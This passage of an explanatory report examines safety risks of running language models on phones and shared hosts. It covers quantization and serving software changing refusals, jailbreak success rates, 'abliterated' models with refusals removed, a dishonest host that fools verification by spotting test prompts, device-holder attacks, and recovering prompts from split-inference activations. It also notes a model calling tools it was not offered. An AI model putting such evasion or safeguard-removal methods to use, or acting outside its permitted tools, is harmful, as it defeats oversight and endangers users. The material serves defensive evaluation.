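Other experiments are much more reassuring. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) had people rate the answers of Llama models. QUIK, a 4-bit method, lowered the safety rating by less than 0.5% from the 16-bit original, although a 2-bit method lowered it more. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, the 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.9 and the version quantized with AWQ scored 72.5.

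The 1.4-point drop on SafetyBench is weak evidence about refusals. The same experiment included an "abliterated" Llama, a version modified to remove its refusals. Human raters found it the least safe, but it scored 73.9 on SafetyBench, exactly the same as the original. A model can pick the safe option from a list and still write the dangerous answer when a user asks for it. SafetyBench would therefore probably have missed the collapse that Kadadekar found.

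The human ratings do not have this flaw, so they are evidence that some 4-bit builds stay about as safe as the original. The compression method matters, as Kadadekar's GGUF results also show, and so does the sample text. Shekar and colleagues, who built the Nexus system, found that a 4-bit GGUF file made with sample text stayed three to six times closer to the original's predictions than AWQ, GPTQ and another common 4-bit format. They compared predictions of ordinary text for a single small model, so the result is at most weak evidence about refusals.

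Model size probably matters too. Kadadekar's worst results came from models with fewer than 3 billion weights, and the losses for the 7-billion-weight Mistral were smaller but still substantial. Larger models may have more margin on dangerous requests. Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models with 13 billion weights or more, especially the strongest ones. The results also don't cover builds such as the phone versions of Gemma 4, which Google trained for low precision.

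Papers disagree about this even when they cite the same study. *MOMAT* (2026) cites the 2024 study *Decoding Compressed Trust* in arguing that quantized models are far easier to manipulate. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites it for the finding that 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or even improves trustworthiness. Both can be right because rounding can strengthen some refusals while weakening others, as in the example with four weights.

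For the nurses' app, a build with 5 or more bits will probably refuse about as often as the original, while a 4-bit build may or may not. There is good reason to doubt that an AWQ or GPTQ build of a very small model will. These estimates don't replace testing the app's own build, but they suggest which builds to test first.

### The same weights on a phone and a server

Identical weights can also give different answers, because chips and programs split up the same sum in different ways and round the results. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost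 equally likely, and everything after that word may change too.

Shekar and colleagues tested the effect of hardware by running the same 8-bit file of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights, on a phone and a server. The model always picked its most likely next word, so random sampling did not affect the answers. The phone answered 70 of 180 test questions correctly and the server answered 73. On 171 of the questions, the two machines were both right or both wrong.

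Those totals are enough to work out how the nine disagreements split. Let *s* be the number that only the server got right, and *p* the number that only the phone got right. Then

*s* + *p* = 9 and *s* − *p* = 73 − 70 = 3,

so *s* = 6 and *p* = 3. Both machines were right on 67 questions and both wrong on 104. The same calculation works for each test:

| Test | Questions | Right only on server | Right only on phone |
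|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60 | 0 | 2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 180 | 6 | 3 |

The server did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference. If each of the nine disagreements were equally likely to favour either machine, they would split 6–3 or more unevenly about 51% of the time. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only if at least eight of the nine favoured the same machine, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The machines may still differ in accuracy, since a rough 95% range for the server's advantage runs from −1.6 to +4.9 percentage points.

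Six of the nine disagreements came from the maths and programming questions, although these made up fewer than half of all questions. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. The first two tests need only a single-letter answer, while a maths solution may run to hundreds of tokens, giving a rounding difference many more chances to change the result.

All 180 questions tested ability and included no dangerous requests, so the comparison cannot show whether the phone and the server would refuse the same requests. It also involved only one phone.

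### How often arithmetic changes a refusal

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) directly tested whether running requests in batches changes a model's refusals. Servers often batch requests, which changes the order in which numbers are added. In principle, whether the assistant refuses a request could then depend on how many other people are using it. Kadadekar gave three small models the same prompts alone and in batches, and software flagged a change on 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the ordinary questions.

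Kadadekar read the flagged answers and found that only 17 of the 63 apparent changes were real. Most of the others were refusals in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or one prompt in 600, and the effect no longer looked like a particular threat to safety. A larger comparison of 15 models found that safety answers changed about as often as ordinary ones. In that comparison, 159 answers changed from complying to refusing and 81 from refusing to complying. The rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and those whose wording was least stable in general also changed their refusals most often.

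Software can remove this effect. Kadadekar took 55 prompts that had seemed sensitive to batching and reran them with vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers. In vLLM's normal mode, 22 answers changed. None changed in a mode that does the arithmetic the same way for every batch size.

Switching to a different inference program can matter more. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran identical 16-bit weights with six different programs on the same type of GPU. The success rate of a set of jailbreaks against a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points across the programs. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the jailbreaks whichever program ran it. With vLLM, for example, the jailbreaks worked 2% of the time against Llama and 52% of the time against the DeepSeek model. We would expect this from the four-weight example, since small errors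 can push a model over the boundary only if it is already close to it.

Hidden settings cause much of what looks like an arithmetic difference. On school maths problems, the DeepSeek model scored 78.5% with the standard research software and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Ollama penalised repetition, which is unhelpful in a calculation that uses the same number several times, and switching this off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an extra marker at the start of the text, and removing that alone raised the score by 7.4 points. Changes to the arithmetic itself had smaller effects, at most 3.5 points, or seven questions, on a science test. Pape and colleagues did not trace the causes of the jailbreak differences in the same way, so hidden settings may account for part of the 8.9 points.

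### Serving faults at Anthropic

Even a developer that controls its own service can have trouble keeping it consistent. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained that three separate, overlapping faults had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. Anthropic was running Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google.

The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, but an unrelated change made it worse, and the rate reached 16% in the worst hour. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. The rate also depended on where customers bought Claude. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud.

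The other two faults concerned Google's chips. One occasionally made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The other arose because the model calculated probabilities for the next token in 16 bits, but the software that prepares programs for the chip had moved some operations to 32 bits. As a result, different parts of the system gave different results for which token was most likely, and the system sometimes dropped that token altogether. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024 but removed it in August, believing it had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault, which returned wrong results only for certain batch sizes and settings.

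Anthropic reported lower-quality answers but no dangerous ones. However, if the missing token had been the first word of a refusal, the model would have had to start its answer some other way. Anthropic's usual tests, which included safety evaluations, did not catch the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. A hospital with one server and two technicians is unlikely to be better at detecting such problems without help.

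### Outside hosts of Kimi and other open models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies may offer it under the same name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists what they may change, including the precision, the prompts, the safety layers and the default settings. Customers usually see only the name and the price.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests hosts of the company's Kimi models by sending each one 4,000 requests and checking the *tool calls*, the structured messages in which a model requests an action from other software, such as looking up a patient's record. In November 2025, all tool calls from Moonshot's own service for the September version of Kimi K2 were in the correct format. Several outside hosts also scored 100%, but others scored only about 72%. The host DeepInfra scored 100% with that version but 87% with Kimi K2 Thinking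 on the same day, so a good result with one model did not guarantee a good result with the next. At another host, Nebius, the model often differed from Moonshot's in when it used a tool, with a similarity score of 51%, where Moonshot considers 80% acceptable.

Moonshot AI reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that differences between hosts are widespread, and it blames many of the strange results it investigated on wrong settings for how the model picks words. Moonshot sells its own service, so it benefits when its competitors look unreliable. However, it published the test program and half of the test requests, so the hosts can check for themselves.

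vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how large the effect of surroundings can be. An engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM got 218 valid tool calls, compared with almost 1,300 on Moonshot's service. The main cause was that vLLM left out a short marker that tells the model it is its turn to answer. After this and another formatting fault were fixed in the template that turns a conversation into the model's input, the number rose to about 1,000. The weights had not changed at all.

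Most of the remaining errors are relevant to safety. In over 300 cases the output failed the format check, and the engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the request had not offered, for instance because an earlier message mentioned them. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that restricts the model to the offered tools, but vLLM lacked that component. A hospital that allowed its assistant to read records but not change them would want that restriction to hold wherever the model ran.

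The maths scores of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, also varied with the host in tests that Willison (2025) highlighted in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, reports a gap of around 10% for two large cloud services on one maths test, and says scores later improved. These tests measured ability, so we can't tell from them whether refusals varied too.

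The loss of safety filters may be the biggest change when a model leaves the cloud. In tests of coding agents, *Permission Denied* (2026) found that the provider of one hosted model had passed 29.9% of requests to a fallback model because of safety rules. Tests of such a service cover the main model, the filters and the fallback model together, and the main model's weights alone may behave differently. According to MOMAT, quantized models on edge machines typically run without extra safety models or monitoring by a server. Even a build that refuses as often as the original would then be less safe, because no other safeguard would be in place when it fails to refuse.

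A shorter conversation limit can have a similar effect. If the phone app makes room in a long conversation by deleting the oldest text, including the system prompt, the model loses its safety instructions partway through.

### How to test each build

The developer should begin with *matched prompts*, giving the original model and the new build the same requests with the same settings. Each request has four possible outcomes: both refuse, neither refuses, only the original refuses, or only the build refuses. Comparing only overall refusal rates can miss a problem, because a build that loses 20 refusals and gains 20 others has the same rate as before. A person should read every answer that changed, since Kadadekar found that most apparent changes were only differences in wording.

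The requests should include harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a nurse's question about how much morphine is dangerous. Otherwise a build that refuses everything would get a perfect score. They should also cover the languages people will use in the app. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tests harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic, whereas Kadadekar used only English. Long conversations need separate tests, because a model that refuses a direct request may comply after ten friendly messages.

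Part of the testing has to happen on the device, with the app's real system prompt, filters and settings. Nexus makes this convenient by sending a list of prompts from its server to a registered phone. The phone runs them on its own copy of the model, and the app sends back the answers, the speed and the battery temperature. Shekar and colleagues used this for ability tests, but it would work just as well for dangerous requests. The developer should write prompts specifically for these tests, so that no patient's data leaves a phone.

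Suppose the build passes every test. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

A model that passes 300 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 1%, and one that passes 3,000 could have a rate of up to 0.1%. When Kadadekar reran 55 prompts with vLLM set to do its arithmetic the same way for every batch size, no answers changed, which puts the upper bound on the rate of changed answers at about 5.5%. That bound applies only to prompts like those 55, which Kadadekar had chosen because they seemed sensitive.

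For the nurses' app, even 3,000 tests are not many. If nurses ask 20 questions a day on each of 10,000 phones, that makes 200,000 questions a day. A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 200 bad answers a day if every question were as risky as the test prompts. Most will be much safer, so the real number should be far lower. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 tests without a failure.

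The rule also requires independent tests, and 300 rewordings of one request are closer to one test than to 300. If the software judging the answers catches only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*. The rule covers only the kinds of requests the developer sampled. An attacker searching for a jailbreak does not sample at random, and may find a failure within an hour that 30,000 ordinary tests missed.

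Testing on phones is slow. At 20 tokens per second, 3,000 answers of 200 tokens each take more than eight hours on one phone, and longer once it gets hot. In the Nexus tests, the phone slowed from 26 to 15 tokens per second between two runs with the same settings as it warmed up. A sensible compromise is to run the full set on a server with the same build and inference software, and a few hundred prompts on each type of phone. This would catch damaged weights and wrong settings with much less testing time on each phone, though it could miss a rare fault that occurs on only one chip.

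Kadadekar offers a score for deciding which builds most urgently need the full set of tests. It is based on the finding that builds that had lost refusals also tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. The score flagged all ten dangerous builds and put 23 of the other 35 compressed builds in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar developed it on these same builds, so a developer would have to recalibrate it for others and should not use it as a reason to skip safety testing.

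A customer who rents a model from an outside host cannot inspect the build, but can compare the hosted model's answers with those of the developer's version. *Token Arena* (2026) does this with 1,024 fixed prompts and scores how closely the probabilities of each token match. A mismatch does not prove that the host is at fault. When *DiFR* (2025) compared five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 prompts, some diverged clearly from the reference, but the cause could have been either heavy quantization or a harmless difference in the conversation template. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes a dishonest host that evades such checks by recognising test prompts and sending them to the genuine model, while ordinary customers get a cheaper one. Customers should therefore mix test prompts with their normal requests.

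Test results also go out of date. *KBF* (2026), which identifies hosted models by the limits of their knowledge, repeated its measurements over nine weeks. By the end, one of the 11 services it could use as a reference had drifted, with the share of its answers that did not match its earlier ones rising from 1.7% to 7.8%. The developer of the medicines assistant should therefore record each test result with the build's hash, the inference software version and the device type, and repeat the test whenever any of those three changes. If the developer relies on an outside host, it will not always know when something has changed, so it also has to test on a schedule.

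## What can an attacker do with a model on a device they hold?

Tests of a build show how it behaves for people who use it as the developer shipped it. An attacker who holds the device can open the app, copy the model, change it, and try inputs on it for months without the developer seeing any requests. If the medicines app is in an app store, they can install it on their own phone instead of stealing a nurse's. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone models, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider such attackers more realistic than those who must control the inputs to another person's phone.

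Possession makes five attacks possible or easier:

| Attack | Access it needs | Victim | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The app's files, or any device that runs the app | Developer | Encryption, isolated hardware |
| Retraining the model to stop refusing | A copy of the weights | Anyone the retrained model helps to harm | Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training |
| Reading private training data | Questions only, but the weights make it easier | People in the training data | Leaving private records out of training |
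| Crafting misleading inputs | A copy of the weights, and a way to get the input to the victim's device | Users of other devices | Training on such inputs, varying the model between devices |
| Altering the weights or settings | Software access to the victim's device, or a victim who installs an altered app | That device's user | Signature checks at startup and at loading |

### Copying the weights

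Many apps store their models as ordinary files, so an attacker can copy one by doing little more than unpacking the app. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of model theft, describes a 2019 study that found 211 models in 16,500 Android apps. Developers had disguised 39.2% of the models, encrypted 19.2%, and left the rest unprotected. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) similarly found that 41% of apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models.

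*THEMIS* (2025) examined 403 apps from Google Play and found 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones, so 98.5% had no encryption, a far worse result on its face than the 2020 figure. The difference doesn't prove that developers have become more careless, because the 2020 figure counts apps, while *THEMIS* counted files in a single common format, and such a search easily misses models that developers have hidden well. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (November 2026) reported that Apple's own models do better by this measure, with readable weights in 368 of 1,137 files (32%), though some of those passed only a weak test.

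Encryption gives limited protection because the app has to decrypt the model to run it, which leaves the weights in the phone's memory. *Mind Your Weight(s)* extracted the models from 18 of the 29 protected apps in which it could get the model to run. Developers reuse models, so 347 apps relied on these same models and protections. *THEMIS* recovered 19 of the 21 encrypted models in its study.

Developers can also scramble the weights so that they make sense only while the model runs. Huang and colleagues report that one such tool, DynaMO, cut the extractable share of weights from 98.76% to 52.52%, but it used 28% more memory, which is scarce on phones. A *trusted execution environment*, a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, offers stronger protection but also has limits.

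A stolen model can be an expensive loss because developing one may cost millions of dollars (*TZ-LLM*, 2025) and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Retraining the model to stop refusing

Anyone with the weights can train them further on any examples they like, or otherwise modify them to remove the model's refusals, as somebody did to make the "abliterated" Llama mentioned earlier.

The harm this does depends on what knowledge the model contains. A phone-sized model without refusals gives a criminal little that open-weight models don't already offer, but a stolen copy of a much stronger model could be dangerous. No safety training is certain to survive retraining, so leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model is a more dependable defence, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Huang and colleagues note that most research on the security of phone models has dealt with image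 recognition, so there are few measurements of this attack on phones.

### Reading private training data

Suppose the hospital trains the assistant further on its own patient letters and then installs it on the nurses' phones. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models memorise some of their training data and can repeat it, including personal details and passwords for other software. If the model ran on a server, the operator could limit how many questions a person asks and notice someone trying to extract names, but an attacker with the model on their own phone can ask as many questions as they like unobserved.

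With the weights, the attacker can also compute the probability the model assigns to each word. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it was trained on, so unusually high probabilities for a particular letter suggest that the letter was in the training data. This attack, called *membership inference*, can reveal that somebody was a patient even if the model never repeats the letter.

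There is little evidence that device holders can do this. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of research from 2019 to 2025, cites a membership attack that was up to 92% accurate. But the attacker was a server coordinating training across many people's wearable devices, and it had access to far more information than the owner of one phone would. The hospital should still keep real letters out of any model it installs on phones, because it cannot remove them from copies that people have already made.

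### Crafting misleading inputs

A *misleading input* looks normal to a person but makes the model give a wrong answer. Having the weights makes such inputs much easier to find. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. An attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, too little for anybody to notice. If they know the weights, they can choose every change to push the total down, and it falls by

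10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

If the attacker guesses, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, a hundredth of what it would move if the attacker knew the weights.

Holding the weights also helps an attacker with real models, which are more complicated. Phone software usually leaves out the functions that calculate how each pixel affects the answer. This does not reliably protect the model, because a tool called REOM can convert the model to restore those functions. REOM converted 92.6% of 244 models from real apps. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that attacks using the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks without access to the weights.

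The attacker still has to get the input to somebody else's device. Huang and colleagues consider this the main obstacle on phones, because people take their own photographs and type their own questions. Spam filters lack this protection because they process whatever strangers send. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, adding invisible characters to 20 text messages changed the label that Apple's filter for Indian English gave to 13 of them. Spammers may not need this trick, because Apple's filters labelled eight or nine of ten unaltered fraudulent test messages as ordinary transactions.

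The nurses' app falls between these cases. Nurses type most questions themselves, but one might paste in a product leaflet written by an attacker. The attacker could have tested many wordings on a private copy of the model to find one that makes the assistant give the wrong dose.

### Altering the weights or settings

An attacker can harm a nurse by altering the medicines app only if they have software access to the nurse's phone or persuade the nurse to install an altered version.

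With that access, an attacker can alter a model's answers by making a tiny change to its file. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* describes a 16-byte change to an Apple model that predicts whom or what the user will interact with next. The model's answer changed for seven of eight test inputs and became a tie for the eighth. The researchers saw no check of the file when the system used it. However, iPhones verify their system files at startup and lock them against changes, and the researchers had already broken this protection on the simulated phone they used. An ordinary malicious app could not have made the change.

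Attackers can also change the code around the model instead of its weights. In one study that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, researchers altered the code that resizes or recolours a picture before it reaches the model, and compromised 81.56% of 320 Android apps. The equivalent in the nurses' app would be editing the system prompt, which takes far less skill than finding the right weights to change.

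The main defence is to verify the whole package, including the settings, each time the app loads it. A tool called MMGuard does this for Android models and adds about half a second to startup. But attackers who can change the app may remove a check inside it, so the operating system or the hardware has to verify the package instead.

### One compromised device endangers the others

Phones with the same build have the same weights, so an input that fools one copy will nearly always fool the rest. The same input can also work across product lines. Apple uses an identical file for its Indian English spam filter on iPhones and iPads, and the invisible characters had exactly the same effect on both.

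In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) assume that a developer ships the same model to every user through an app store. An attacker unpacks one copy, learns its weights and defences, crafts misleading inputs on it, and uses them against devices they cannot open. The experiments used several types of image-recognition model and three standard image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures (CIFAR) and photographs (ImageNet). The researchers compared models in software and used no phones.

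When all devices shared a model, the usual defences failed. Adversarial training, which trains a model on misleading inputs so that it learns to resist them, stopped none of the attacks. Adding randomness to the model stopped at most 5.19% of attacks, and less than 1% if the attacker could try ten times.

The proposed defence, VeilNN, gives each user a slightly different model. At moderate strength, it stopped an average of 49.19% of attacks across five attack methods, so about half of the misleading inputs still transferred to other models. It made the models 3.29% less accurate on average. Training a separate model for each device stopped somewhat fewer attacks and would be too expensive for any developer to do for every download.

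Stopping half of the attacks is useful against an attacker who gets one attempt, but less useful against one who can keep trying. If three different inputs each independently had a 51% chance of working on a device, at least one would work on 88% of devices.

### Why a different architecture may not help

It might seem enough to give each device a model with a different structure. But a misleading input exploits the model's answers, and models with different structures can give the same answers. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describe how this works for a common type of artificial neuron, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one device computes

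3 × max(0, 2*x*)

and another computes

0.3 × max(0, 20*x*).

The two devices store completely different weights, but both return 6*x* when *x* is positive and zero otherwise. Any *x* that produces a wrong answer on one device therefore produces the same wrong answer on the other. Splitting a layer in two and joining the results also changes the file without changing the answers. In the VeilNN study, two older tools that disguise a model's structure did not stop attacks from transferring.

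To stop misleading inputs from transferring between models, a defence has to change some of the answers, which reduces accuracy. VeilNN does this by making small random changes to the weights. Oesch and colleagues point out that misleading inputs often work across models trained separately for the same task, so even a real difference in training may not be enough.

Varying the structure also makes it harder for an attacker to recover the original model by averaging copies. If every copy were the original plus independent random noise, averaging 100 copies would cut the noise to about a tenth and nearly recover the original. Attacks on VeilNN's models succeeded 80.03% of the time when the attacker had the original, compared with 45.51% when the attacker had one device's copy.

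The same group also proposed BMO, which randomly changes the direction of each row of weights, treated as a vector, while keeping its length. *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that BMO stopped 68.68% of attacks and lowered accuracy by 1.08 percentage points. This does not show that BMO is better than VeilNN, because the BMO tests counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the particular wrong answer the attacker wanted, while the VeilNN tests counted any wrong answer.

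Giving each phone its own model would also leave the developer with 10,000 builds of the nurses' app instead of one, each with its own hash and signature, and the developer could not test them all thoroughly. Oesch and colleagues recommend measuring how the protection weakens as an attacker captures more devices, which the October studies did not do. They also warn that different models don't help if the devices share a password or a software flaw. Each phone should therefore have its own credentials, and none should hold a key that can sign updates for the others.

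### What researchers have shown on real devices

The table shows how close each experiment came to a real attack. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed most of these studies. The power readings come from *Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel*.

| Attack | Tested on | Result | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a model and running it elsewhere | 1,511 popular apps | Worked for 1,250 | Real apps |
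| Adding hidden behaviour to a model | 116 Android apps | Worked for 54 | Real apps |
| Inferring a model's structure from timing | A phone graphics chip | 97.2% accurate with disguised names | Real chip; reveals structure, not weights |
| Extracting a model from power readings | Jetson Nano board | Up to 96.7% success, or 87.5% in a harder test | Real board |
| Draining the battery with a sabotaged model | Two phone processors | 14–21% more energy used | Real chips; attacker must tamper with training |
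| Changing 16 bytes of an Apple model | Simulated iPhone | Changed 7 of 8 answers | Real model, simulated phone |
| Transferring misleading inputs between varied models | Image collections | About half transferred | Software only |
| Membership inference | Five sets of activity data | Up to 92% accurate | Attacker runs the training server |

There is therefore strong evidence that attackers can copy and alter models in real apps. The evidence is weaker for attacks that read a running model from outside. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that extraction from memory and through physical signals often works in the laboratory but fails on real apps. Nayan and colleagues could not reproduce many of the published attacks and defences they examined. In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the device or app they attacked, so the results show what is possible but not how often criminals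 do it.

Oesch and colleagues ran no experiments, but they suggest a good way to make such claims comparable. A developer who calls a device secure should state how much time, how much equipment and how many captured devices the attacker has. They also distinguish attackers in physical possession of a device who can read its storage and measure its power use from those with a laboratory that can open the chip. A thief who takes a nurse's phone almost certainly belongs to the first group.

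Research on defences has concentrated on theft. Of the 44 defence studies reviewed by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, 27 protect intellectual property and none addresses misleading inputs, although about a third of the attack studies do. The gap is probably smaller than these counts suggest, because the review searched only for papers about models on devices, and most research on resisting misleading inputs is about models in general.

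### What local running protects

Running a model locally also removes some threats. If a nurse's question never leaves the phone, nobody can intercept it on the network or steal it from the developer's server. A stolen phone exposes only one nurse's questions, rather than the questions of all 10,000 nurses that a break-in at the server could expose.

Running a model locally tends to protect users' privacy but put the developer's secrets at risk. A data centre keeps the weights in a few guarded places, whereas the app puts a copy on 10,000 phones, and an attacker needs only one of those copies.

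Running the model locally doesn't protect users from malware on their own phones. *FlexServe* (2026) notes that the Linux kernel, the core of Android, has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities, and that an attacker who takes over the kernel can steal both the weights and the user's data. But such malware is a poor argument against running the model locally, because it could also read questions the nurse typed into a cloud service.

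The privacy benefit also disappears if a central service can access the devices. In 2021, hackers gained access to 150,000 live customer cameras through the poorly secured systems of the camera company Verkada. Oesch and colleagues point out that running AI locally on these cameras did not protect the people being filmed.

### How the ranking changes with the model

The next table ranks the five attacks by how much additional harm an attacker could do after getting hold of one device. The order is a judgement and assumes that the phone models were not trained on private records.

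| Rank | Open small model on a phone | Proprietary phone model | Model steering a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altering a copy that someone relies on | Copying the weights | Crafting misleading inputs |
| 2 | Crafting misleading inputs | Retraining it to stop refusing | Altering the weights or settings |
| 3 | Reading training data | Crafting misleading inputs | Copying the weights |
| 4 | Retraining it to stop refusing | Altering a copy that someone relies on | Reading training data |
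| 5 | Copying the weights | Reading training data | Retraining (it has no refusals to remove) |

If the medicines app uses an unmodified Gemma model, an attacker can get the weights, retrain them and craft misleading inputs without access to a phone. Theft therefore hardly matters, and the main risk is that an attacker alters the copy a nurse uses. If the hospital had trained the model on patient letters, the main risk would be that an attacker extracts training data from it.

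A developer with a proprietary model has more to lose from copying, and having a copy also makes most of the other attacks easier. If the proprietary model is based on a public one, it is less secret from the start. In one study that Huang and colleagues describe, attackers identified the public models behind real Android apps and used them to make misleading inputs that worked on 38 of 53 apps.

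For a vehicle, misleading inputs are the first concern because an attacker can put them on a public road. Someone could buy one car, study its model, and design a sticker that makes other cars of that type misread a sign, without ever touching those cars. The transfer rates from the October studies may not apply here, because the studies did not test road scenes and a sticker has to work at different distances and in different light. But even a much lower rate would be serious at a busy junction.

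Defences also need more care in a vehicle. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who can set off a tamper alarm may be able to shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment. Similarly, if a car stops whenever its model fails a check, anyone who can make the check fail can stop the car in traffic.

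## What leaks when one request is shared between a device and a server?

Running the medicines assistant on a phone protects a nurse's question only if the question stays there. But a model small enough for a phone cannot handle every request, so some apps also use a server, in one of two ways. In *fallback*, the phone sends the whole request to a larger model on a server when its own model is not good enough. In *split inference*, the phone runs the first layers of a large model and sends the resulting numbers to the server, which runs the rest. Whoever runs the server can often work out the text from these numbers, even though the text itself never leaves the phone.

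### What a split sends and what it saves

Take Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with 32 layers. Between layers, it represents each token as 4,096 numbers (its layer width) of 16 bits, or two bytes, each. For a question of 100 tokens, the phone therefore sends

100 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 819,200 bytes,

or about 0.8 MB. At roughly four characters per token, the question itself takes up 400 bytes, so the split sends about 2,000 times as much data. On a weak connection that uploads one megabit per second, this takes 6.6 seconds. Using 8 bits per number would halve it.

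The device first sends values for the whole prompt, then for each token of the answer as the model writes it (*RAC*, 2026). In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) built a version in which the local machine also runs the last layers, so the server does not produce the answer as text either. Each token of the answer then needs about 8 KB in each direction, so a 200-token answer adds about 3.3 MB.

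The delay is worse than the data use, because every token waits for a round trip. Cunningham split Mistral 7B between a desktop graphics card and a cloud GPU and measured 120 milliseconds per token: 77 for the network, 26 for the local card and 16 for the cloud GPU. At that speed, a 200-token answer takes 24 seconds, including more than 15 seconds of waiting for the network. An app that sent the question as text would wait for the network roughly once per answer.

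What the split saves is memory. The local card needed 2.0 GB, whereas all the weights at 16 bits take up about 14 GB. Splitting therefore makes sense for a device that cannot hold the model, but not for one that can. Cunningham's card could hold it, and produced 39 tokens per second alone but only 8.3 with the split. Even with no network delay, the remaining 43 milliseconds of work per token would have limited the split to 23 tokens per second. (Better software could probably reduce this, since the card spent as long on its four layers as it needed for all 32 when it ran the model alone.)

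Cunningham also had the system guess several tokens ahead and check them in one round trip, but this raised the average speed only to 9.3 tokens per second. Splitting looks better for larger models, because the network delay stays the same while the work moved to the server grows. A model with 12 billion weights ran at 8.0 tokens per second, almost as fast as the smaller one.

### Why the numbers are not anonymous

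The phone sends numbers instead of text, but the same text always produces almost exactly the same numbers. Somebody who has the phone's layers can guess a text, run it through them and compare the result with the numbers the phone sent.

An attacker can recover the text one token at a time, because in models like Mistral 7B the numbers for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker tries every token in the vocabulary of about 32,000 in first place, keeps the one whose numbers match, and moves on to second place. For a text of 100 tokens, this takes at most about 100 × 32,000 = 3.2 million tries, which is easy for a computer. Guessing the whole text at once would be hopeless, because there are about 32,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of that length.

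Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, cite a proof that different texts almost never produce identical numbers, so an exact match identifies the text. Their own attack works on the whole prompt at once. It starts with random values for every position and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the result closer to the numbers the server received. It then replaces each value with the nearest real token. On the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B, the attack took about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card.

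The phone cannot simply remove the revealing information before sending the numbers, because the server's layers need much of it to answer the question.

### How much text attackers recovered

Fan and Wang gave their attacker all the weights. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) also tested attackers who lacked the weights but could run their own texts through the model and train a second model to translate its numbers back into words. In *From Prompts to Responses*, Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) tried to recover the answer as well as the prompt, in an arrangement like Cunningham's where the customer holds the first and last parts of the model.

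In the table, the F1 score falls when the attacker misses tokens or adds wrong ones. BLEU measures how many short word sequences match. A perfect reconstruction scores 100% on F1 and 1 on BLEU.

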